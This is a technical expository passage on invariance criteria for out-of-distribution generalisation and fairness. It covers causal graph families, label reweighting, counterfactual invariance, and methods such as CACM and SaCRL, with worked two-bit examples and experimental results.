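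Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, prove that marginal invariance of the features implies independence of any scores computed from them, and that class-conditional invariance implies separation. Predictive invariance of the features does not guarantee sufficiency of the scores. If a score gives the same value to patients with different chances of disease, and groups contain these patients in different proportions, that value can correspond to different disease rates in different groups. Sufficiency does hold if the score is the probability of disease given the features.

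They then apply known impossibility theorems from fairness, which rule out the same pairs of invariances as the proofs above when group and label are dependent. Their claim that marginal invariance and separation conflict even with more than two classes is too strong, since the dark spot satisfies both.

Their experiments show how the conflict affects performance. They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, and removed half of the positive examples from one group to widen the difference in class frequencies. The results on the Dutch dataset are typical of what the theory predicts. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model scores a random positive above a random negative.

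| Training on Dutch | Ranking accuracy | Gap in share flagged | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Marginal matching | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Class-conditional matching | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Marginal matching lowered ranking accuracy by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular datasets and widened the error-rate gap on four of the five. On the X-ray tasks, it lowered ranking accuracy by only 0.01 and narrowed the gap. None of the methods matched the features exactly, and on the X-rays a separate classifier could still partly recover the group from them, so this was a weaker test of the theory. The group could be predicted almost perfectly from the ERM features on the X-ray tasks, and removing some of that excess information may have helped.

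Parikh and colleagues also trained models on data with equal class frequencies, then tested them as the frequencies moved apart. Under marginal matching, the gap in the share flagged grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional matching, the error-rate gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. The proof is that changing class frequencies changes the overall mixture of features but not the features within each class.

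### Reweighting to common class frequencies

A natural response to the impossibility result is to equalise class frequencies across environments before requiring joint invariance. Each example of class y in environment e gets weight π*(y) / πₑ(y), where π* is a common reference, such as 50% for each class. In the environment with 80% positives, positives get weight 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and negatives get 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Positive examples with shape +1 go from 60% of the data to 0.6 × 0.625 = 37.5% after weighting, the same share as in the balanced environment. The other three combinations of class and shape also match.

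The reweighted joint distribution is π*(y) · Pₑ(φ(X) given y). Reweighting makes the first factor the same in every environment, so joint invariance after reweighting is equivalent to class-conditional invariance before it. This guarantees only that every predictor has the same reweighted risk in every environment, and its actual risk still varies with the class frequencies.

To recover the full guarantee, a developer must use the deployment frequencies as π*. Luo and Ren bound the gap between reweighted training risk and deployment risk, for a loss of at most M, by

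2M · (distance between class frequencies + average distance between feature distributions within each class)

Both distances are zero when the weights are correct and class-conditional invariance extends to deployment. Each class in deployment must also occur in training, because reweighting cannot create examples of a missing class. Luo and Ren's bound is loose when the weights are imperfect. When the screening model moves from 20% disease to 5% without reweighting, their bound allows a change of 30 percentage points. The bound of Tachet des Combes and colleagues allows 2.6, and the true change is 0.6. Luo and Ren's bound is tighter when the mismatch within classes is the larger problem.

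A developer who learns the deployment frequencies only after training can correct the predictions instead. Federici and colleagues multiply each class's predicted probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. For a shape bit of +1, a model trained on balanced classes predicts 75% positive and 25% negative. If 80% of deployment examples are positive, the products are 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2 and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, and rescaling gives 92% positive. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) makes the same point about recovering the target's joint distribution, and notes that the target's class frequencies are often known in practice. For the twelfth clinic, a health ministry might have a survey of local disease rates.

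Reweighting also assumes that class frequencies should be corrected and P(φ(X) given Y) should be kept. Federici and colleagues tested this assumption on two variants of the coloured digits in which class frequencies differ between environments. In one variant, each label produces high and low digits in fixed proportions. In this variant, no representation had predictive invariance. Class-conditional invariance was the only criterion that reduced the deployment error due to changed label probabilities without discarding all the information in the picture.

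In the other variant, the environment changes how common high digits are, and a high digit has a 75% chance of a positive label everywhere. High digits make up 40% of the first environment and 80% of the second, so positives make up 45% and 65%. Here the digit has predictive invariance, and the predictive criterion reduced the deployment error while the class-conditional criterion failed. (IRM-trained networks did much worse than the ideal criterion on both variants.)

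Balancing the classes in the second variant would do harm. A high digit originally has a 75% chance of a positive label in both environments, but after reweighting the chance is 79% in the first and 62% in the second. Luo and Ren prove that a class-conditional mismatch makes the label probabilities given the features differ between environments, but they assume that the label distributions differ at least as much as the feature distributions. Their theorem does not apply here, because the share of high digits changes by 40 points and the share of positives by only 20.

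## How causal structure decides which invariance is right

Class-conditional invariance worked on one variant of the coloured digits and failed on the other, although the pictures in both look alike. The variants differ in whether the label determines the digit or the digit determines the label. Researchers describe such differences with causal graphs.

### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, as in disease → damaged vessels → photograph. Two variables can be statistically dependent only if a path of arrows, pointing in any direction, connects them. The variables between them on the path determine whether it transmits any dependence.

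- In a chain (A → B → C) or with a common cause (A ← B → C), A and C are dependent overall but independent among cases with the same value of B.
- With a common effect (A → B ← C), A and C are independent overall but dependent among cases with the same value of B.

The common effect is the less intuitive pattern. Suppose a ward admits only patients with pneumonia or a broken leg. The two conditions are unrelated in the population, but any patient on the ward without a broken leg must have pneumonia.

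A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables that makes them dependent even if neither affects the other.

### Counterfactual invariance

The four invariances compare distributions over many patients. A clinic wants the stronger property that switching off a lamp does not change the model's answer for any individual patient.

Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a definition. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the lighting, and let X(z) be the input that would have resulted if Z had been z and nothing else had changed. A predictor f has *counterfactual invariance* to Z if

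f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A developer cannot confirm this from ordinary data, because the nurse photographs each eye under only one lighting condition. But counterfactual invariance has statistical consequences that the developer can test if the dataset records Z. Veitch and colleagues derive these consequences and find that they depend on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

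Their examples are product and film reviews. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the helpfulness label. A film's star rating reflects an opinion the reviewer had before writing, so the label causes the text. Suppose f is counterfactually invariant to Z, where Z might be the sentiment of a product review or the genre of a film.

| Structure | Independence that f must satisfy |
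|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f(X) ⟂ Z given Y |
| The text causes the label, and a confounder links Y and Z | f(X) ⟂ Z |
| The text causes the label, and the way people selected the data links Y and Z | f(X) ⟂ Z given Y |

The last row also requires the link between Y and Z to be *purely spurious*, meaning that once we know Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't affect, the rest of the text carries no further information about Y.

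These are the class-conditional and marginal conditions, with a recorded nuisance Z in place of the environment. The rows follow from the path rules. When the label causes the text, any path from Z to the unaffected part of the text runs through Y, so comparing cases with the same Y blocks it. When the text causes the label and there is a confounder, Y is a common effect of the text and the confounder, so the path is already blocked, and comparing cases with the same Y would open it. A class-conditional penalty would therefore penalize a model even if it used only the unaffected part of the text.

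### Tests on review text

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning the language model BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They added either a marginal or a class-conditional penalty to the usual loss.

In one experiment, the label was whether a review gave a high star rating, so the label causes the text. A coin flip Z decided which of two meaningless suffixes to add to common words such as "the", and the researchers sampled the reviews so that Z agreed with the label only 30% of the time. They then swapped the suffixes in test reviews and counted how often the predicted label changed. It changed in 1.4% of reviews with the class-conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal penalty. Marginal penalties strong enough to help also lowered accuracy.

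Another experiment used a natural nuisance, the sentiment of the review, with the star rating as a proxy. The task where the text causes the label was to predict helpfulness, and the task where the label causes the text was to predict whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". The label agreed with sentiment 30% of the time in training and 20% to 80% of the time in the test sets.

Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the agreement rose, and on helpfulness it was worse than chance at 80% agreement. As the theory predicts, the marginal penalty gave the most robust models for helpfulness and the class-conditional penalty did so for the clothing tag. Both penalties lowered accuracy somewhat on data like the training data. The wrong penalty could be worse than none. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

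The researchers created the link between sentiment and helpfulness by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews, so they knew the causal structure in advance, which a developer usually doesn't. A further test used a link that nobody designed, in a dataset of sentence pairs called MNLI. Annotators wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a given label, such as "contradiction", and contradictions contain words like "not" unusually often. The class-conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, while the marginal penalty did no better than using no penalty.

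### One hidden cause, three families

A developer who knows which clinic each photograph came from may not know how bright the room was, or that brightness matters. Wang and Veitch therefore treat the nuisance Z as unobserved and work with the environment E instead.

Their Z is a cause of the input that does not cause the label but is associated with it. For example, staff may be more likely to leave the light on for patients with worse eyesight, which would make a bright photograph weak evidence of disease. A hidden confounder U produces the association by affecting both Z and Y. Environments differ only in how common each value of U is, and every causal mechanism stays the same:

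Pₑ(X, Y) = Σ over values u of P₀(X, Y given u) · Pₑ(u)

P₀ has no subscript e because it is the same in every environment. Z affects only part of the input, and I will call the rest the *stable part*. In a retinal photograph, the stable part is something like the state of the blood vessels. The last assumption is that U is not a common cause of the stable part and the label.

Only three families of graphs meet these conditions. If the label causes the stable part, U must act on the label. If the stable part causes the label, U can act on either one, but not both.

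| Family | Main path | Example from Wang and Veitch | Invariance of the stable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | E → U → Y → stable part | Retinopathy, which damages the vessels in the photograph | Class-conditional |
| Confounded-descendant | E → U → stable part → Y | Predicting disease from many medical tests, with patient demographics as the nuisance and hospitals as environments | Predictive |
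| Confounded-outcome | E → U → Y ← stable part | Predicting whether readers find a review helpful, with the writer's cheerfulness as the nuisance and product types as environments | Marginal |

The last column again follows from the path rules. In the anti-causal family, comparing cases with the same label blocks the path from E to the stable part. In the confounded-descendant family, comparing cases with the same stable part blocks the path from E to the label. In the confounded-outcome family, the label is a common effect, so the stable part is already independent of E.

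A counterfactually invariant representation is a function of the stable part alone, so it has the same invariance as the stable part. If there is no nuisance Z, the anti-causal family reduces to label shift and the confounded-descendant family reduces to covariate shift.

The causal family depends on how people produced the label as well as on what the photograph shows. Wang and Veitch class retinopathy as anti-causal because the disease damages the vessels. But if the label is the grade a specialist assigns after looking at the photograph, the vessels cause the label. If the clinics also differ in their mix of patients, the problem is confounded-descendant, and predictive invariance is the right choice for the same photographs.

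Some plausible shifts fit none of the three families. Explaining the extra damage among diseased patients at the rural clinic would require an arrow from U to the vessels that bypasses the disease, which the anti-causal family does not allow. A new diagnostic threshold changes the mechanism that produces Y, which all three families hold fixed. Wang and Veitch acknowledge that nobody knows how often real shifts meet their conditions.

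### The three families in two bits

The two-bit example can illustrate each family. In all three versions, the shape bit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment.

In the anti-causal case, the label is generated first, and the share of positives varies between environments. Shape and colour are then generated from the label. Shape matches it 75% of the time, and colour matches it at a rate that also varies between environments.

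In the **confounded-descendant** case, the data-generating process sets shape first, and the share of examples with shape +1 varies. The label copies shape 75% of the time, and colour copies the label at a rate that varies.

In the **confounded-outcome** case, shape takes each of its two values with equal probability in every environment. The label equals shape half the time and a hidden bit U the other half. Colour always equals U, and the share of examples with U = +1 varies across environments.

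In the last version, U matches a fair coin half the time, however common each value of U is, so the label agrees with shape 50% + 50% × 50% = 75% of the time.

The table compares two environments. The quantity that varies (the share of positives, of shape +1 or of U = +1) is 50% in one and 80% in the other.

| Version | Share with shape +1 | Share with shape +1 among positives | Share of positives among shape +1 | Invariance that shape satisfies | Accuracy of the shape rule |
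|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | 50%, 65% | 75%, 75% | 75%, 92% | Class-conditional only | 75%, 75% |
| Confounded-descendant | 50%, 80% | 75%, 92% | 75%, 75% | Predictive only | 75%, 75% |
| Confounded-outcome | 50%, 50% | 75%, 69% | 75%, 90% | Marginal only | 75%, 75% |

The shape rule works equally well in all six environments. But strictly enforcing marginal, class-conditional or predictive invariance would discard shape in two of the three versions, and enforcing joint invariance would discard it in all three.

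In the confounded-outcome version, colour reveals U completely, so shape and colour together satisfy predictive invariance. If they agree, the label is certain, and if they disagree, both labels are equally likely. Keeping colour does no harm here and gives better probabilities than shape alone. Colour becomes dangerous when the hidden cause has two parts, one that acts on the label and one that sets the colour, and how often the two parts coincide changes. The rule that predicts the label from colour is then right 75% of the time if the parts always coincide but only 25% of the time if they are always opposite, while the shape rule is right 75% of the time in both cases.

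### How much robustness each family gives

Satisfying the right invariance does not mean the same thing for deployment in each family.

In the confounded-descendant family, the predictor built on the stable part that is best in training is also best in any new environment of the family. This is the strongest of the three guarantees.

In the anti-causal family, the formula for per-class risk in the section on class-conditional invariance implies that only a change in class frequencies can raise the risk. Wang and Veitch conclude that a predictor will be nearly optimal in deployment if these frequencies change little, and they think that limited label shift is common in practice. They give no data on how common it is, and the iWildCam wildlife photographs are one counterexample.

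The confounded-outcome family has no general guarantee. The two-bit version does well because shape and U have additive effects on the label, whose average is half of shape plus half of U. Making U = +1 more common raises the chance of a positive label by the same amount for both values of shape, so a positive label is always more likely when shape is +1 than when it is −1. Veitch and colleagues prove a guarantee for this additive case if the average label does not change and the association is purely spurious.

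Without additivity, the guarantee does not hold. Suppose the label copies shape when U is +1 but is always negative when U is −1. If U is +1 in 90% of training examples, the shape rule is 95% accurate. If U is +1 in only 10% of deployment examples, its accuracy falls to 55%, while always answering "negative" would be 95% accurate. Shape is equally likely to be positive or negative throughout, so it satisfies marginal invariance exactly. A developer who correctly identifies this family and enforces the correct invariance therefore removes the nuisance but does not prevent this drop in accuracy.

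### Reweighting the labels is a causal assumption

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) relies on predictive invariance, so it should suit the confounded-descendant family and fail in the anti-causal one when class frequencies differ. For the anti-causal case, Wang and Veitch propose *generalised IRM*, which reweights the training data to common class frequencies, as in the previous section, and then applies IRM. They prove that class-conditional invariance is enough to satisfy the generalised constraint, whatever the common frequencies are.

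They tested this on the two bits with four training environments.

| Environment | Share of positives (anti-causal version) | Colour agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Training 2 | 90% | 80% |
| Training 3 | 30% | 85% |
| Training 4 | 70% | 95% |
| Deployment | 50% | 10% |

Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The predictor was trained with IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, using settings that avoid the failures Kamath and colleagues found. A positive output means the predictor predicts a positive label.

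| Shape | Colour | IRMv1 output | IRMv1 output with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2.53 | 1.16 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.93 | 1.08 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.08 | −1.11 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.19 | −1.03 |

Without reweighting, the predictor answers "positive" only when both bits are +1. In deployment, this happens for 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5% of positives and 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5% of negatives, so the predictor gets 7.5% of positives and 77.5% of negatives right. With balanced classes, its accuracy is 42.5%, which is worse than guessing. Even this figure depends on the predictor's output being −0.08 when only the colour bit is +1. If that output were slightly above zero, the predictor would always follow colour and be right 10% of the time.

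With reweighting, the answers follow shape and the accuracy is 75%. The outputs are close to ±1.10, the natural logarithm of the 3-to-1 odds that shape alone justifies.

Wang and Veitch then kept the same numbers but generated shape first and the label from shape, which makes the problem confounded-descendant. The results reversed, with plain IRMv1 giving 1.1 or −1.1 depending only on shape and the reweighted version giving 0 for every input.

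Balancing the classes causes the same harm here as in the second variant of the coloured digits. Before reweighting, a shape of +1 means a 75% chance of a positive label in every environment. After reweighting, the chance is 87.5% in the environment where 10% of examples have shape +1, and 56% in the one where 90% do. As a result, IRMv1 stops using shape as well as colour.

Developers commonly balance the classes when they use IRM, often without documenting it, but balancing changes which causal structure the method assumes. This problem doesn't show up in the original coloured digits dataset because its classes are equally common in every environment. Either direction of causation between shape and label can then generate the data, and IRM works with or without balancing.

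### No single constraint fits every shift

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no single independence condition works for every causal structure. They consider *attributes*, recorded properties that affect the input but do not cause the label, such as the background of a picture. They assume that hidden causal features determine the label, and distinguish four types of shift by how the attribute relates to the label.

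| Type of shift | Relation between attribute and label | Example | When the causal features are independent of the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | The hospital that prepared a tissue slide, in tumour detection | Overall and within each class |
| Causal | The label causes the attribute | The background in Waterbirds, whose makers pasted water birds mostly onto water and land birds mostly onto land | Within each class |
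| Confounded | A common cause affects both | The region in a set of satellite images, where some regions have too many images of certain kinds of land use | Overall |
| Selected | Both affect whether an example enters the dataset | Genre and rating in a dataset that includes only films with many reviews | Within each class |

The selection example comes from Veitch and colleagues, and the others come from Kaur and colleagues. The proof is that no condition relating the features, the attribute and the label appears in all four rows. Under a confounded shift, the causal features are independent of the attribute overall but not within each class, while under a causal or selected shift they are independent within each class but not overall.

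They also prove that any independence that the causal features satisfy is necessary for equal risk, in the sense that a predictor that violates it has different risks in some pair of environments. For every fixed condition there is therefore a type of shift on which it is the wrong one, even if the data have only one attribute. (A constant predictor satisfies every condition, so the theorem has force only for predictors that use the input.)

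The hospital example holds only if the mix of causal features is similar across hospitals. If more women visit one hospital, for example, the causal features depend on the hospital, and the comparisons are valid only among patients of the same hospital. On photographs of toys where lighting depended on the type of toy, a model trained with a penalty that compared images within each class and environment reached 85.4% accuracy in a new environment, against 72.7% with a penalty that compared all images together.

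The Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization algorithm takes the type of each attribute from the user and applies the matching penalty. It can handle several attributes of different types at once, but it cannot remove the influence of a nuisance attribute that nobody recorded.

### Passing the test without being invariant

Each independence condition follows from counterfactual invariance in the right family of causal structures, but none of them implies it. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in both training environments, a feature that encodes colour would pass the class-conditional test, even though repainting the image would change the feature every time.

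Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that, for an output with two values, no set of independence conditions limits how often switching a variable Z would change the output. For example, suppose Z is +1 or −1, and a hidden fair coin decides whether the output copies Z or reverses it. The output is +1 half the time whatever Z is, so it is independent of Z, but switching Z would always change it. If the coin instead decided between always +1 and always −1, the observed data would be identical, but switching Z would never change the output.

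In practice the gap may be smaller. An output that reverses at random carries no information about the label, so training for accuracy would not favour it. In the experiments on reviews, enforcing the right condition made predictions more stable when the researchers altered the text. But the experiments covered only one language model and a few kinds of alteration, and the theorem rules out a general guarantee.

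Fawkes and Evans also raise a more basic objection to counterfactual invariance itself. They prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is counterfactually invariant to Z only if it ignores every variable that Z affects. If Z affects all the inputs, only constant functions qualify. Lighting affects every pixel of a photograph, so the theorem seems to imply that a screening model counterfactually invariant to lighting can't use any of the photograph.

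The words "almost all" matter here because they allow exceptions, which would have zero probability of coming up if we chose the probabilities in a model at random. Cameras are not random models, so they can produce such exceptions. For example, if a brighter lamp multiplied every pixel by the same number, the ratio of two neighbouring pixels would not depend on lighting, even though each pixel would. Fawkes and Evans give a similar exception, in which Z adds either 0 or 2 to a number and so never changes whether the number is odd or even.

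But the objection does apply to extreme conditions. In complete darkness, every retina gives the same black photograph, so a model gives every patient the same output. If the model is counterfactually invariant to all levels of lighting, each patient must also get that output in the light, and the model is constant. A model can be both strictly invariant and useful only over a range of lighting in which photographs of different retinas still differ.

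Strict invariance can also discard information that is reliable everywhere. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the input is 1 if Y and Z are both 1, and 0 otherwise. An input of 1 therefore means that Y is 1 in any environment. But switching Z changes the input whenever Y is 1, so a counterfactually invariant predictor must make the same prediction for both inputs. When the association between Y and Z is purely spurious, strict invariance loses no such information. If every value of Z also occurs with more than one label, Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk, under the same conditions as their earlier guarantee.

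### Altering the input directly

*Data augmentation* avoids the choice among families by training on altered copies of the inputs, such as brighter and darker versions of each photograph. Wang and Veitch prove that if the alterations change only the nuisance and cover all its values, then requiring φ to give a photograph and its copies the same features produces the best counterfactually invariant predictor, whichever of the three graphs is correct. Adding the copies to the training data without that requirement also works if the nuisance is purely spurious.

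The conditions are hard to meet. An alteration that looks harmless can change the label, as when recolouring a bird in a photo makes it look like a different species. Developers can simulate only the nuisances they have thought of, so they may cover brightness but miss a worn camera. They also have to choose how far to vary the brightness. Too narrow a range may leave out the lighting at the twelfth clinic, but a range that extends to complete darkness would require the model to give every patient the same answer.

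## Finding the right invariance from data

Altering the inputs directly works only for nuisances that a developer can simulate. To handle other nuisances, the developer has to know the causal structure, which can be only partly inferred from the training data.

### Testing for the type of shift

Kaur and colleagues sort shifts by how a recorded attribute, such as colour, relates to the label. Under an independent shift the two are unrelated, which can be checked with an independence test. If they are related, Kaur and colleagues give a rule for telling the other three types of shift apart.

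1. Compare examples that have the same attribute value. If the label is independent of the environment among them, the shift is *selected*: both attribute and label affected which examples entered the dataset.
2. Otherwise, compare examples that have the same attribute value and the same label. If the input is independent of the environment among them, the shift is *causal*: the label causes the attribute.
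3. If both tests fail, the shift is *confounded*: a common cause affects attribute and label.

Three versions of the two-bit example illustrate the rule. In each, colour is the attribute and shape is a cause of the label. In the causal version, colour copies the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. In the confounded version, the label copies shape half the time and a hidden fair coin the other half, and colour copies the coin 90% or 80% of the time, depending on the environment. In the selected version, colour starts out unrelated to the label and is +1 for 50% of examples in one environment and 80% in the other. Selection then keeps every example whose colour matches its label, plus a quarter of the rest.

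| Version | Share of positives when colour is +1 | Share with shape +1 among positives with colour −1 | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 80%, 80% | Not needed | Selected |
| Causal | 90%, 80% | 75%, 75% | Causal |
| Confounded | 70%, 65% | 92%, 86% | Confounded |

The rule needs strong conditions. The dataset must record every attribute, all the attributes related to the label must be of the same type, and the features that cause the label must have the same distribution in every environment.

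The rule's answer also depends on where the environment acts. In the confounded-outcome version from the previous section, the environment changes how common the hidden cause is, and colour always equals that cause. Positives make up 75% of the examples with colour +1 in both environments, so the rule returns "selected". A developer who trusted it would enforce class-conditional invariance where marginal invariance is right.

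The rule fails if the causal features vary between environments. The environment then affects both the label and the image through those features, so both tests fail for all three types and the rule always returns "confounded". Kaur and colleagues conclude that observed data cannot separate the types in this general case and that a person has to specify the type. They argue that this is easier than drawing a full causal graph. For example, a pathologist may not know every cause of a tumour's appearance but does know that the hospital's staining method has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

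### Choosing the constraint from a declared type

The algorithm Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM) takes the types from the user, or a causal graph if the data do not fit the four types. Given a graph, CACM uses the path rules to look, for each recorded variable, for a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the causal features are independent of the recorded variable among cases with the same values for that set.

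CACM then adds one penalty per attribute to the ordinary training loss. Each penalty is a kernel distance between the feature distributions of examples with different attribute values. For a causal or selected attribute, CACM compares only examples of the same class. For a confounded attribute, it compares examples regardless of class.

Where possible, it also compares only examples from the same environment, in case the causal features vary between environments. They vary in the toy photographs, where each environment contains different toys, and removing this restriction lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 79.7%. On coloured digits, where the environments contain the same kinds of digit, the restriction raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

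Declaring the wrong attribute types can remove most of CACM's benefit. On images of toys that varied in both lighting and camera angle, CACM reached 69.6% accuracy. When the researchers swapped the declared types of the two attributes, accuracy fell to 65.1%, close to the 64.0% of ERM. With the wrong constraints, accuracy was also sensitive to the penalty weight and fell below 40% as that weight grew.

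### Letting training choose

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026), Behnam and Wang try to do without the declaration. Their method, SaCRL, learns φ while choosing among Wang and Veitch's three families.

The method uses the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) to measure how badly φ violates each invariance. HSIC is the squared distance between two kernel points of the kind described in the section on marginal invariance, one for the joint distribution of two variables and one for the distribution they would have if they were independent. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

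- The marginal violation is the HSIC between φ(X) and E.
- For the class-conditional violation, SaCRL predicts φ(X) from Y and E from Y by regression, subtracts the predictions, and takes the HSIC between the two remainders.
- For the predictive violation, it does the same after predicting Y and E from φ(X).

Training then goes as follows.

1. SaCRL trains with ERM, so that it starts from features that predict the label.
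2. It draws a batch from every environment and computes the violations V₁, V₂ and V₃.
3. It gives invariance k the weight exp(−βVₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ), so a smaller violation gets a larger weight.
4. It adjusts φ and the classifier to lower the average loss on the worst half of the environments plus λ times a *soft minimum* of the violations, −(1/β) · log Σₖ exp(−βVₖ).
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 while raising β from 1 to 50.
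6. After training, it reports the structure whose invariance has the smallest violation.

Suppose the violations are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. At β = 1 each invariance gets roughly a third of the weight, so φ moves towards all three at once. At β = 50 the weights are 81%, 18% and 1%. Raising β gradually is useful because early violations are noisy. When Behnam and Wang chose a single invariance at every step instead, the share of runs that found the correct structure fell from 89% to 79.5%.

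The proof behind the regression step assumes that each variable equals a function of the variable used to predict it, plus noise that does not depend on that variable. A yes-or-no label rarely fits this assumption. Suppose the chance of a positive label is 75% for one feature value and 25% for another. Subtracting the prediction from a positive label, coded as 1, leaves 0.25 for the first value and 0.75 for the second, so the remainder depends on the feature value. If the frequencies of the two feature values also differ between environments, the remainders of Y and E are dependent, and the measured predictive violation stays above zero even when predictive invariance holds exactly.

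### How often it finds the structure

On synthetic data with ten features and three environments, SaCRL found the intended structure in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 samples and at least 95% with 5,000. With 500 samples, the rate was 68% in the hardest case. The number of environments mattered as much as the number of samples. With 2,000 samples from the confounded-descendant structure, SaCRL found the intended structure in 71.5% of runs with two environments, 89% with three and 96.5% with four.

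The theory cannot explain these figures. For a kernel that never exceeds 1, Behnam and Wang bound the probability of a wrong choice by 6 · exp(−nη²/2048), where n is the number of examples per environment and η is the smallest violation that a predictive φ can have under a wrong invariance. If η is 0.1, the bound falls below 5% only at about 980,000 examples per environment.

The synthetic data are also a doubtful test of the causal argument. In the anti-causal data, the classes are equally common in every environment, so class-conditional invariance implies the other three (see the section on joint invariance). A φ that satisfies it therefore gives a three-way tie between marginal, class-conditional and predictive invariance. Measured in bits, the class-conditional violation equals the sum of the marginal and predictive ones, so it is never smaller than either. SaCRL's choice of the anti-causal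 structure must therefore depend on how the kernel measures are scaled or estimated. The same applies to the coloured digits, where it chose that structure in 92% of runs.

The confounded-outcome data have a different fault. Their stable part is noisier in some environments than in others, so it breaks marginal invariance, but it satisfies predictive invariance because the label depends on it by a fixed rule. High accuracy shows that SaCRL can tell the three generators apart, but not that it finds the invariance the theory prescribes.

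The tests on published Bayesian networks are better evidence. These networks are causal graphs with probabilities attached, and they model lung disease, protein signalling and patient monitoring. Behnam and Wang picked a label in each network, took the variables around it as the input, and created environments by changing a hidden cause. Before training, they checked by simulation that the right invariance held and the competing one failed. In 20 runs on each of five such problems, SaCRL chose the right invariance 75% to 95% of the time, while a method that always chose the same one would be right on at most three of the five. None of the five is anti-causal, because this construction cannot produce that structure.

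SaCRL also reports a margin, the difference between its two largest weights. On synthetic data the choice was correct in 42% of runs with a margin below 0.1 and in 95% of runs with a margin above 0.5.

The results on real images were less clear. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Behnam and Wang trained on three styles at a time and used a *permutation test*, which shuffles the environment labels many times to find how large a violation arises by chance.

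| Style left out | Class-conditional weight | Predictive weight | Marginal weight | Probability of so large a violation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| Art paintings | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.021 |
| Cartoons | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.037 |
| Sketches | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.014 |

The test rejects even the least violated invariance, shown in the last column, so it rejects all three on every split. Behnam and Wang therefore describe the chosen structure as the closest one and do not claim to have identified the true one. The chosen structure changes between splits, which they take as a sign that SaCRL responds to the data. But leaving out a different style does not change whether the object causes the picture or the picture causes the label, so the choice probably reflects how the particular styles differ.

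The permutation test does not reliably detect when none of the candidate invariances fits, either. In a simulation where input and label cause each other, it rejected all three invariances when one causal direction was somewhat stronger. When the two directions were equally strong, no candidate fitted, but the average p-value was 0.18, too high to reject any of them.

### Does the right invariance cost the least accuracy?

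SaCRL rests on the appealing argument that a predictive φ can satisfy the right invariance, but can satisfy a wrong one only by discarding information about the label. A constant φ always satisfies marginal and class-conditional invariance, so Behnam and Wang exclude it by considering only representations whose worst-case training risk is close to the best possible.

That restriction can also exclude the right answer. In the two-bit example with balanced classes, colour is 80% accurate in the worse training environment and shape is 75% accurate, so shape does not qualify if "close to the best" means within less than five points. Spurious features are a problem because they raise training accuracy, so comparing training accuracies favours them.

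For each invariance, the next table gives the most accurate representation that satisfies it in training. In the last column, positives make up 50% of one environment and 80% of the other.

| Invariance | Balanced classes | Different class frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Colour, 85% | Constant, 65% |
| Class-conditional | Shape, 75% | Shape, 75% |
| Predictive | Shape, 75% | None |

Choosing the invariance that reduces accuracy least works when class frequencies differ, because it selects class-conditional invariance, which leads the representation to use shape. When the classes are balanced, it selects marginal invariance, which doesn't reduce accuracy but leads the representation to use colour.

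Behnam and Wang's theorem rules out this case by assuming *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph. Colour is independent of the environment only by coincidence, because the classes are balanced and colour predicts the wrong class equally often for both. But dataset builders routinely balance classes, and the coloured digits have the same coincidence. SaCRL's deployment accuracy on them was 45%, which was better than the methods it was compared with but no better than guessing.

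The environments also have to differ in the distributions that the candidate invariances concern. If P(X) is the same in all of them, every φ satisfies marginal invariance, so a small violation is no evidence that marginal invariance is the right choice. Likewise, every φ satisfies class-conditional invariance if P(X given Y) does not vary, and any φ that keeps all of the input satisfies predictive invariance if P(Y given X) does not vary. Behnam and Wang recommend measuring the variation in all three distributions before training and dropping any candidate whose distribution does not vary.

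This advice can remove the correct structure. If clinics differ only in disease rate, P(X given Y) is constant, so the check drops the anti-causal structure, which is the true one, and leaves two invariances that penalise using the blood vessels. Under pure covariate shift, it drops the confounded-descendant structure in the same way. In both cases the raw input already has the right invariance, and ERM would be better than either remaining penalty.

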